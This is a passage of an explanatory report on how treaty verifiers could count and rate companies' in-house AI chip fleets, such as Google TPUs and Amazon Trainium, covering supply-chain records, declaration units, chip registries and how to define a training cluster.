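# Verifying in-house AI chip fleets under international agreements

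## Why chips a company makes for itself are hard to count

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) design their own. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the largest training runs, mostly by controlling chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the drafts focus on chips because they are expensive and specialized, and a leading model needs thousands of them. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

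To enforce a limit of this kind, somebody has to know how many accelerators each party has. Accelerators are easiest to count when they are sold. When Nvidia sells GPUs to a cloud company (one that rents out the computers in its data centers), an invoice records the price and the buyer's name. Nvidia then includes the money in its published revenue, which came to $111 billion for AI computing products in the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said the company sold four million GPUs of its Hopper generation outside China for about $100 billion, or $25,000 apiece, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, divided revenue by reported prices and got 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. This suggests that an outsider can get within about 15 percent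 of the seller's own count, although the check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted some of its price assumptions in light of Huang's figures.

Google designs its TPUs, pays the chip company Broadcom to get them made, puts them in its own data centers and trains its Gemini models on them. It publishes no count of its TPUs, and the ones it keeps have no retail price or outside buyer.

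Amazon's Trainium shows how wrong an outside estimate can be. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite data on two large sites, statements by Amazon and analysts' reports. In February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures. Most of its ranges span a factor of about two.

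A company's in-house fleet is the set of accelerators that it designs, has made under contract and operates itself. A vertically integrated developer is a company that has such a fleet and also builds AI models to run on it.

### The supply chain and its records

Google's engineers begin work on a TPU by deciding how many calculations the chip will do per second, how much memory it will carry, and how it will connect to neighboring chips. Google keeps the design files. A verifier would want little from them beyond the performance figures, which determine how much weight to give each chip in a count.

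Broadcom does the physical design, turning the architecture into a layout that a factory can print, and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom therefore has the purchase records for both Google's orders to Broadcom and Broadcom's orders to the factory. Publicly, it reports only one quarterly figure for AI chip revenue, which combines TPUs with other customers' chips and networking equipment.

The factory belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. A 12-inch wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. TSMC's production logs can show how many wafers it ran on each order and how many dies passed their tests. But for most TPUs the customer on the order is Broadcom, so an inspector would still have to learn which Broadcom orders are Google's. TSMC also publishes its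 revenue for each generation of manufacturing process ($8 billion for 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025). Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate how many wafers the whole industry gets, but the figures are not broken down by customer.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and each TPU model needs a known amount, so the memory invoices should provide a second count of the chips. However, different companies hold the invoices for different models. According to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments*, Broadcom normally buys the memory and adds a markup of 15 to 20 percent. For Zebrafish, a TPU that Google is developing with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek and that enters production in late 2026, Google buys the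 memory itself. A verifier who asked only Broadcom for memory invoices would therefore miss the Zebrafish chips.

TSMC also does most of the packaging. Its process, CoWoS, mounts the dies and memory stacks on a common base to make a package, which is the finished chip. The packaging line is the first place where anyone can count accelerators, because earlier steps produce only parts, and some of those are scrapped when a failed packaging attempt ruins a die and its memory together. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts' figures.

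Timing complicates any comparison between counts at these steps. Epoch AI assumes that a processor die leaves the foundry about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that memory and packaging capacity go into the accelerator about eight weeks before the sale. Two firms that count honestly on the same day, but at different steps, will therefore get different totals, and the gap will be wider when production is growing fast.

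After packaging, the chips go to an assembler, which mounts them on boards and puts the boards in racks. Chip sellers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be the assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. So for a while, a firm that neither designed the chips nor will use them may hold the delivery notes and serial numbers for a large batch. Getting the racks installed and running in a data center can take weeks or months more.

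A data center's operator keeps its own inventory, maintenance logs and power bills. If the chips are Nvidia GPUs, a verifier can compare these records with Nvidia's invoices. The two firms have opposing reasons to get the number right, because Nvidia wants payment for every chip and the buyer won't pay for chips it didn't receive. By contrast, Google itself orders, receives and runs the TPUs in its data centers. The nearest party with an opposing interest is its supplier Broadcom, whose records end at delivery.

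Company accounts don't supply the missing numbers for in-house chips. Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 divided $21.4 billion of inventory into raw materials, half-built products and finished goods, and Epoch AI could use those lines to infer recent production. Epoch AI found Google's and Amazon's inventory lines uninformative because outside partners make their chips.

Paperwork exists for every step of making an in-house chip, but it is split among half a dozen firms in several countries, and nobody currently has the right to collect it and add it up.

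### Degrees of integration

No company does all of this alone, and the label "in-house" covers some quite different arrangements.

Google buys from an outside supplier and increasingly supplies other companies. It has long rented TPUs to its cloud customers. In December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the AI company Anthropic had placed a $10 billion order for TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By November 2026, TPU customers included Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026). Such deals leave invoices, which helps a verifier, but the verifier also has to subtract every outside sale from the total to find out what Google kept.

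Even a contract does not always make clear who owns the chips. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan describes an agreement to let Anthropic "access" another five gigawatts of TPU-based computing from 2027, which does not specify who will own the hardware. Broadcom has also brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support computing projects for Anthropic and OpenAI, and closed a first $35 billion tranche in June, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. These financiers may own a share of the chips, or at least have a list of them.

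Amazon does more of its chip design in-house than Google does. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and the outside firms it uses, Marvell and Alchip, have smaller and reportedly less lucrative roles than Broadcom has at Google. Amazon earns money from the chips by renting them through its cloud. In an April 2026 letter, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the chip business's annual revenue rate at over $20 billion, and at about $50 billion if Amazon sold its chips the way other chip companies do. Both figures cover the same hardware. Neither can be converted into a number of accelerators, because Amazon's chip revenue also includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor.

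Huawei sells its Ascend chips to others and also runs some itself. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes one of Huawei's own sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers as a group, so its ownership data do not show how many Huawei keeps.

More companies are developing their own chips, including Microsoft with Maia. Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom and has TSMC make them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, and expects to deploy three gigawatts of them by the end of 2028. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, runs finished models and does not train new ones. *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI will use the chip only internally for now but has not ruled out a wider release. Broadcom began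 shipping it in the summer of 2026 and has a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027.

Broadcom's order book covers many of the AI chips that Google, Meta and OpenAI are building for themselves. It may be the most useful single set of records in the industry for a verifier, though Google's work with MediaTek is already making it less complete.

### Units and fleet sizes

Accelerators differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Google alone brought out four new TPU systems within a year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Researchers therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. They divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the same figure for an H100, then multiply the result by the number of chips.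 Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

This conversion is based on a chip's theoretical computing power. What the chip achieves in practice also depends on memory, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw calculation is usually the bottleneck.

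People also disagree about what counts as one chip. Huang gave his Blackwell total as six million, but he was counting dies. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, which is why the figure above is three million. If two governments agreed on a number of "GPUs" without defining the term, their counts could differ by a factor of two even if both were honest.

Google has by far the largest in-house fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All of them except Google got most of their capacity from Nvidia. All Chinese companies together held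 just over 5 percent.

Figures from the end of 2025 are already well out of date. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with twice the total capacity of the previous quarter's shipments and half that of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025. Simply adding these chips to Google's fleet would be a mistake, because Broadcom now makes TPUs for outside buyers too.

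In February 2026, Amazon officially reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Each is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so the total is a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents. More than 500,000 of the chips were in Project Rainier, a cluster that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. By July, Amazon was describing the growth of its chip business in dollars, at an annual rate above $25 billion. Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips of their own than Google or Amazon, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership data.

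### What a verifier has to do

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, July 2026) reviews eight proposals for agreements or for ways to verify them, and sorts their measures into three tasks for a verifier: preventing chips already under monitoring from being used to break the rules, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. In-house fleets make some of these tasks easier and others harder.

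When an AI company rents computers, the cloud provider's contract and bills record how much it used. Google owns its chips, trains its own models, and decides from week to week how to divide the machines among research, search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the part of the company that builds Gemini, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, a third of what Google owned. The estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and Epoch AI attributes the width of that range to uncertainty about how Google allocates its capacity.

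New chips look easier to count. Koopmanschap and Barten think that verifiers could follow every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored site, because production depends on so few firms. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and does most of the packaging, three companies make the memory, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An in-house chip such as a TPU leaves no sales invoice, but it still has to pass through the same few factories as an Nvidia GPU, so production is the natural place to count an in-house fleet.

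Hidden chips worry Koopmanschap and Barten most, since smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. They are partly reassured by Epoch AI's ownership data, which assign 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and the rest to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unexplained. However, Epoch AI estimates a total and divides it among likely owners rather than tracking individual chips. If it underestimates how many chips a company has made for itself, the missing chips won't appear in the unexplained remainder.

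Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and look only at what is technically feasible.

How exact the count must be depends on the limit being enforced. Training limits are set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, as distinct from FLOP/s, which measures a machine's speed. Four of the eight proposals include a training limit. The lowest comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would also require approval and monitoring for runs starting at a hundredth of that limit. They chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computation. Some existing models exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*,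 by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a limit ten times higher. The two highest limits are in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Both also propose a licensing system for smaller runs. Some of the four proposals would also restrict the speed or size of groups of chips.

The last column of the table shows what these limits mean for a count. The figures assume that 40,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of Google's TPU capacity at the end of 2025, work as one machine at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. That peak is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take roughly twice as long.

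| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Approval or license from (FLOP) | Time for 40,000 H100-equivalents to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 9 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 3.6 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1 year |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1 year |

An error of 1 percent in the count of one company's chips is therefore tolerable under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which the missing chips would need a year of uninterrupted work to reach, but far too large under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Present estimates are much less accurate than that. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs differ by 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If that many chips could work as one machine, they would pass even the 10^27 limit in about ten days.

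## What the declaration must state

A declaration is a party's formal statement of the chips, sites and uses that an agreement covers. Arms control often starts with one. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers listed their largest warships and the tonnage of each. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their own draft. A chip declaration likewise needs a list of objects and a measure of how much each one counts. Both are harder to settle for chips than for warships, because parties may not agree on what counts as one chip, and an owner can change a chip's measured capacity with a software update.

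### Units of account

The choice of unit can change a count greatly. Huang, for example, counted three million Blackwell packages as six million dies. The table expresses the same shipments in four units. For simplicity, it assumes that every chip was a B200 and went into one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. It takes the B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

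| Unit | Blackwell shipments | What a company could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 6 million | Memory, and whether the die ended up in a working chip |
| Package | 3 million | How many dies are inside and how fast they are |
| Rack | about 42,000 | Chips in smaller servers, in storage or on the road |
| Total 16-bit FLOP/s | about 7 × 10^21 | Memory, and where the chips are |

An agreement can't simply adopt the maker's own usage. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would name its next racks after the number of dies, so a rack with 72 Rubin packages, each holding two dies, would become the "NVL144". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, apologized on stage for the change, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap*. Later that year he forecast sales of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And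 Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). If he was still counting dies, that is 10 million packages. At a trade show in January 2026 Nvidia went back to "NVL72", according to notes on the chip by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Huawei's chips raise the same problem. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with Huawei hardware, describes an Ascend 910 package that also holds two dies, each with its own 64 gigabytes of memory.

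Dies are a suitable unit to count at the foundry, but an inspector can't count them inside a sealed package. Racks are the quickest unit to count in a data center, but their contents vary. Nvidia's Rubin generation alone comes in five rack types with different chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Google groups its TPUs into pods, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists pods of 256 to 8,960 chips. A company that declared only racks could also keep any number of undeclared chips in storage.

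Packages are a better unit, since each one can carry a serial number and can't be split without breaking the chip. But a count of packages doesn't reflect their speed. By the same pod figures, Google's TPU v6e is 4.7 times as fast as its v5e in 16-bit arithmetic. If Google replaced each v5e with a v6e, its package count would stay the same while the computing power of those packages grew almost fivefold.

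A declaration of total FLOP/s would show that growth, and US law already uses a similar measure. Under export regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, license applicants must add up "total processing performance" (TPP) chip by chip. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. But inspectors can't count FLOP/s on site, so they couldn't check a total declared on its own. It is probably best to declare packages, each with its number of dies and its speed, and add up the speeds to get the total.

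### Rating a chip without a datasheet

The accuracy of that total depends on the speed rating of each chip. Nvidia publishes specifications because its customers want them, and Google does so for the TPUs it rents out. A company that keeps all its chips doesn't need to publish a datasheet, and under an agreement it would benefit from a low rating.

Published ratings for the same Chinese chip can differ widely. Epoch AI uses a 16-bit speed of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second for Huawei's Ascend 910C, while *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses 600 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 of these chips in 2025, so the choice of specification alone changes their total computing power by more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found three inconsistent figures for the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. The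 chip is worth 0.26 of an H100 by its 8-bit speed, 0.35 by its 16-bit speed and 0.28 by its TPP.

Some of this comes from bad data, but even with perfect data, a site's computing capacity would depend on the numerical precision used to measure it. Accelerators can work with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers. They run faster with fewer bits, but how much faster depends on the chip. Nvidia rates a data center with 40,000 Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 7 × 10^20 in 8-bit, while an H100 is only twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A Rubin chip is therefore equivalent to four H100s at 16 bits and almost nine at 8 bits, and the whole site is equivalent to about 160,000 H100s at 16 bits or 350,000 at 8 bits.

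Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. These measures are equivalent for the H100 but differ by more than a factor of two for Rubin, because TPP also takes 8-bit speed into account. The draft would therefore have to pick one. Their rule for measuring a training run counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher. A chip's rating could similarly use whichever precision gives the highest result.

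A chip's speed rating doesn't measure its memory. The H100 and the later H200 have the same peak speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can read it over 40 percent faster. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak speed rose about sevenfold between Nvidia's A100 and its B200, but memory bandwidth rose only about fourfold. Speed alone therefore overstates how much newer chips have improved on work that is limited by memory. Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than speed, but they would still require monitoring for any group of chips with more memory than 16 H100s, a threshold that ten H200s exceed.

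A registry can avoid arguments over how to combine speed, memory and connections into one score by listing memory in a separate column. The US government considered a combined score for its export controls on supercomputers. Its old formula arguably underrated one type of supercomputer, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The suggested replacements ranged from counting processors to formulas that included memory and interconnect bandwidth, and all of them raised problems of definition.

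Even the peak speed of a well-known chip depends on the clock speed assumed. An A100 can do about 110,000 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick, and each step counts as two operations. At the top clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, this gives the advertised 312 trillion operations per second. But Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, notes that Nvidia has used 1,305 megahertz to calculate the A100's peak for a supercomputer benchmark, and that HPE/Cray, which builds supercomputers, used to assume the base clock of 1,095 megahertz. At the base clock, the peak falls to 242 trillion. Makers also sometimes double the peak figure by assuming that half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Scher and colleagues' definition excludes this doubling.

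Peak speed is harder for the owner to manipulate than speed achieved on real work, which depends on the task and the software. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), which compares accelerators from seven product lines, warns that even the measure of how busy a chip is may be defined differently across platforms. A company could also lower its achieved speed by running bad software on the day of the test.

Accepting the company's own rating is easy and can begin on the first day, but if a chip is never sold, no customer will complain when the figure is wrong. An independent lab could test sample chips instead, as the US already requires for some exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies that want case-by-case review for sending chips such as the H200 to China must have every shipment tested. The lab, which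 must have no financial stake in the deal, picks a representative sample and confirms that TPP, memory size, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth are no higher than stated. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the chip's launch. That rule would also be useful for companies that quietly revise their own designs.

This test would not work unchanged under an international agreement. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there, which China would be very unlikely to accept for Huawei's chips. A more serious problem is that the lab measures the chip as it arrives, so a company could cap the clock speed in the sample's firmware and remove the cap later in its own data center. In-house chips may also run only with the company's own software, so the lab would depend on the company it was checking.

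A rating calculated from the chip's design is harder to falsify in this way, because firmware can't add multiplying circuits to a finished chip. The verifier needs to know the number of those circuits and the highest clock speed the chip can sustain, which requires seeing part of a secret design and confirming that the finished chip matches it. The methods work best together. The company states a rating, the verifier calculates a maximum from the design, a lab looks for samples that run faster than stated, and the highest result is recorded in the registry. If a company refuses access to the design, the verifier could assign a deliberately high rating until the company grants it.

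### Who declares

The designer, owner, operator and user of a chip can be four different companies. In Project Rainier, Amazon designed the Trainium2 chips and runs them, and Anthropic trains Claude on them. Epoch AI cites an analyst report that Anthropic is the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needs more of the chips than Amazon does for its own services. Google and Broadcom have decided to sell some TPUs, so Google will not own every TPU that Anthropic trains on. If each company declares the chips it considers its own, Amazon and Anthropic could both declare the more than 500,000 chips in Project Rainier, or neither could because each expects the other to do so.

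Governments would be the parties to an agreement, and Scher and colleagues would make each one responsible for all the large groups of chips in its jurisdiction. Each government still has to tell companies which of them fills in the declaration. The operator is the natural choice because it houses the chips and can read their serial numbers. The owner should confirm the entry. The designer should supply the rating and a list of every chip made to its design, which inspectors can compare with factory records.

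Users have to declare too, because a training limit applies to a whole training run, and a run can use chips from several suppliers. If a developer used 6 × 10^23 FLOP on Google's chips and the same amount on Amazon's to train one model, the total would exceed a 10^24 limit by 20 percent, but neither supplier would see a violation because only the developer can add up the two amounts. For any run large enough to need approval, Scher and colleagues would require parties to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of total compute before it starts.

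Public information would not fill gaps in the declaration. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses which chips trained which model or how the work was divided among suppliers. Among about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40 percent. The US export rule offers some precedent for making companies name users, since it requires a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

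When Google trains Gemini on TPUs in its own data centers, it is the chips' designer, owner, operator and user. This makes the declaration easy to fill in, but Google is the only company that signs it.

### The registry entry

A chip registry tracks each accelerator by a unique identifier from manufacture to destruction. Scher and colleagues ask for the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, with serial numbers "where available". An in-house chip needs a more detailed entry because there may be no invoice or datasheet to consult later.

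| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unique identity and factory batch | Links the chip to production records |
| Model and number of dies | Prevents confusion between dies and packages |
| Peak speed at each precision, memory size and bandwidth | Gives the rating and shows what it omits |
| Designer, owner, operator and main users | Shows who must answer questions |
| Site, building and rack position | Lets an inspector find the chip |
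| Interconnect | Shows which other chips it can work with |
| Status and date of last change | Separates running chips from spares, chips in transit, failed chips and prototypes |

The declaration should count every chip, whether it is installed, spare or failed. Spares should count at their full rating because a technician can install them quickly. Scher and colleagues propose counting broken, defective and surplus chips as working until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction, and banning the salvage of their parts without permission. Operators will dislike having to store dead hardware while they wait for a certificate, but without such a rule, the easiest way to hide a working chip would be to report it as failed.

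Chips in transit should stay on the sender's account until the recipient confirms their arrival. Otherwise a sender could report chips as delivered and keep them. Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer, and would let inspectors watch. They don't say whether moving a chip between two halls of the same site counts as a transfer, which matters to a company that rearranges its machines every week.

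Prototypes are a special problem with in-house chips, because the designer has working samples months before it has a final specification. A sensible rule would require the designer to register every sample that can run a program, with a provisional rating calculated from the design. A handful of samples is harmless, but a designer could train a model on a "pilot batch" of several thousand.

Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days to submit the first register and ask for an update at least every 90 days. That is slow compared with production. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon took delivery of about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025, so a register updated every 90 days could have been missing more than 300,000 of them just before an update. Parties should therefore add an entry when a chip leaves the packaging line and update it whenever the chip moves, fails or gets a new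 operator. The quarterly report would then be used to check this running record.

### Tracking chips or tracking data centers

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that declarations should start with individual chips, even though listing a few hundred buildings would be simpler. Their main reason is that a developer could split a large training run among sites too small to notice. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so power use alone would not identify the ones relevant to an agreement.

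Scher and Thiergart also point out that most data centers have nothing to do with AI. A rule for all large data centers would send inspectors into buildings that run banking systems or classified government networks just to check for AI chips. They put the non-AI share of data center power use at more than 80 percent, but that figure dates from 2024 and AI's share has grown since. Their remaining argument, that fewer than 20 factories can make the chips, is less outdated.

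Factory tracking doesn't cover the millions of chips that companies have already installed, so the search for those has to start with buildings. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Buildings are also easier to keep track of than chips, because a truck can carry away a few racks overnight.

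Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should monitor both chips and sites, and rely more on the chips. The case for monitoring both is even stronger for in-house fleets. In-house chips leave no sales record, which makes them harder to track, but companies like Google and Amazon keep many of them at sites too large to hide. A list of chips and a list of sites, drawn up separately, can expose errors in each other. If a company quietly moves 2,000 chips to an undeclared building, its list of sites will look the same, but an inspector who checks serial numbers will find 2,000 of the listed chips missing.

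### Firm A's declaration

Firm A is an invented company that designs its own accelerator, has a foundry make it, and uses the chips to train its own models. It declares 1,000,000 identical accelerators. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and is equivalent to one H100. They sit in 15,625 racks of 64, divided equally among five sites, so each site has 3,125 racks and 200,000 chips. Firm A owns and operates all of them and is their only user. To keep the arithmetic simple, the fleet has no spares, failed chips or prototypes, although a real fleet would have some of each.

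Together the chips have a peak speed of 10^21 FLOP/s. If they all worked as one machine at 40 percent of that speed, they would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes and a limit of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

Even small omissions matter under the lower limit. One undeclared rack of 64 chips could do 10^22 FLOP in four and a half days, and Scher and colleagues require approval at that level. If Firm A could write off 2 percent of its chips as broken without proof, those 20,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours.

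An inspector can check the number of racks by counting them. An extra 75 racks at one site would mean 4,800 undeclared chips. The chips' performance rating is harder to check. If each chip were 20 percent faster than Firm A stated, the fleet would have 200,000 more H100-equivalents than declared, as much as a sixth site would add, but the number of chips would still match the declaration.

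## Deciding which machines form one cluster

A cluster is a group of accelerators that can train one model together. Firm A's declaration lists a million chips at five sites, but a verifier cannot tell from it how many belong to the same cluster. Most draft agreements attach duties to clusters as well as to chips. A hobbyist may keep a few accelerators unreported, a company must declare or license a larger group, and some drafts would forbid the largest groups. These rules cannot be applied without a boundary between one cluster and the next, and a company that draws its own boundaries can keep every group just under the limit.

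### How accelerators are joined

The fastest links run inside a rack or a pod, a group of chips wired so closely that software can treat them almost as one large chip. A slower network joins the pods in a building, and fiber-optic lines join one site to another.

In Google's TPU v4 and TPUv7 pods, each rack holds 64 chips wired as a 4×4×4 cube, and optical switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the cubes. Software can turn the mirrors to join racks at opposite ends of a hall, bypass a rack with a failed chip, or split the pod among several jobs, all without recabling. An inspector therefore could not determine by tracing the cables which racks were working together at a given time.

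Google groups its current training chip, the TPU 8t, into pods of 9,600 chips, according to its *Our eighth generation TPUs*. A network named Virgo connects the pods. Google Cloud says Virgo can link up to 134,000 chips and carry 47 petabits per second from one half of the network to the other, or at least 350 Gbit/s per chip. A separate network, Jupiter, connects the chips to storage and to Google's long-distance lines. Google Cloud says all of these together allow more than a million TPUs at several sites to form one training cluster.

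Amazon puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and joins four servers with its NeuronLink cables to make an "UltraServer" of 64 chips. The Trainium3 version, launched in December 2025, holds up to 144. A conventional data center network connects the UltraServers, and Amazon says a Trainium3 cluster can have up to a million chips.

Huawei uses its own connection standard, UnifiedBus. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950, a system of 8,192 chips planned for late 2026, and a cluster of 64 such systems with more than 500,000 chips.

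Alibaba's chip design unit, T-Head, has also expanded from single Zhenwu accelerators to rack-sized "supernodes" that cloud customers can rent, according to Wang (2026) in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*. In September 2026 Alibaba presented the next chip, the Zhenwu V900, which is due to enter mass production in early 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that one cluster could hold up to 500,000 of them, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026). The specification sheet lists 216 gigabytes of memory and 1,200 gigabytes per second between chips, but Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, notes that it gives no FLOP/s figure, not even a theoretical one.

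### Why pod size does not limit a training run

Companies like to publish pod sizes, and a verifier might be tempted to use them as cluster sizes. This would be a large mistake.

| System | Chips in the most tightly wired group | Largest cluster announced | Group as share of cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | over 1,000,000 | under 1% |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
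| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | over 500,000 | 1.6% |

A training run can extend beyond one pod because not all of its parts need equally fast links. Developers usually split one copy of the model among the chips of a pod, or part of a pod, and those chips need fast links because they constantly exchange intermediate results. Other pods hold other copies and process different data. At the end of each training step, the chips average the corrections from all copies, so every copy starts the next step identical. That exchange is large but happens only once per step, so a slower network can carry it.

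Whether a cluster is defined as one pod or a million chips matters even under the loosest training limits. Google gives the speed of a TPU 8t pod as 121 × 10^18 operations per second, which is probably a 4-bit figure. If the chips run half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and achieve 40 percent of their peak, a single pod would need about 16 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while a million chips would need less than five days.

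Pod sizes are still useful to a verifier because they determine how large a model a company's most tightly wired groups of chips can train efficiently without using the building network. The racks are also easy to recognize. But if a declaration listed each pod as a separate cluster, a verifier would learn almost nothing from it about the largest run the company could carry out.

### Existing definitions

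The US government wrote the first official definition of an AI cluster in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that met three conditions. The machines had to be in a single data center, have a combined theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, and be "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s. "Transitively" means that if machine A has such a link to B, and B to C, all three belong together even without a direct link from A to C. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

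The order didn't specify numerical precision, so its threshold of 10^20 operations per second could mean 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit. Google's TPU 8t pod exceeds the threshold at its advertised speed but not at half that speed.

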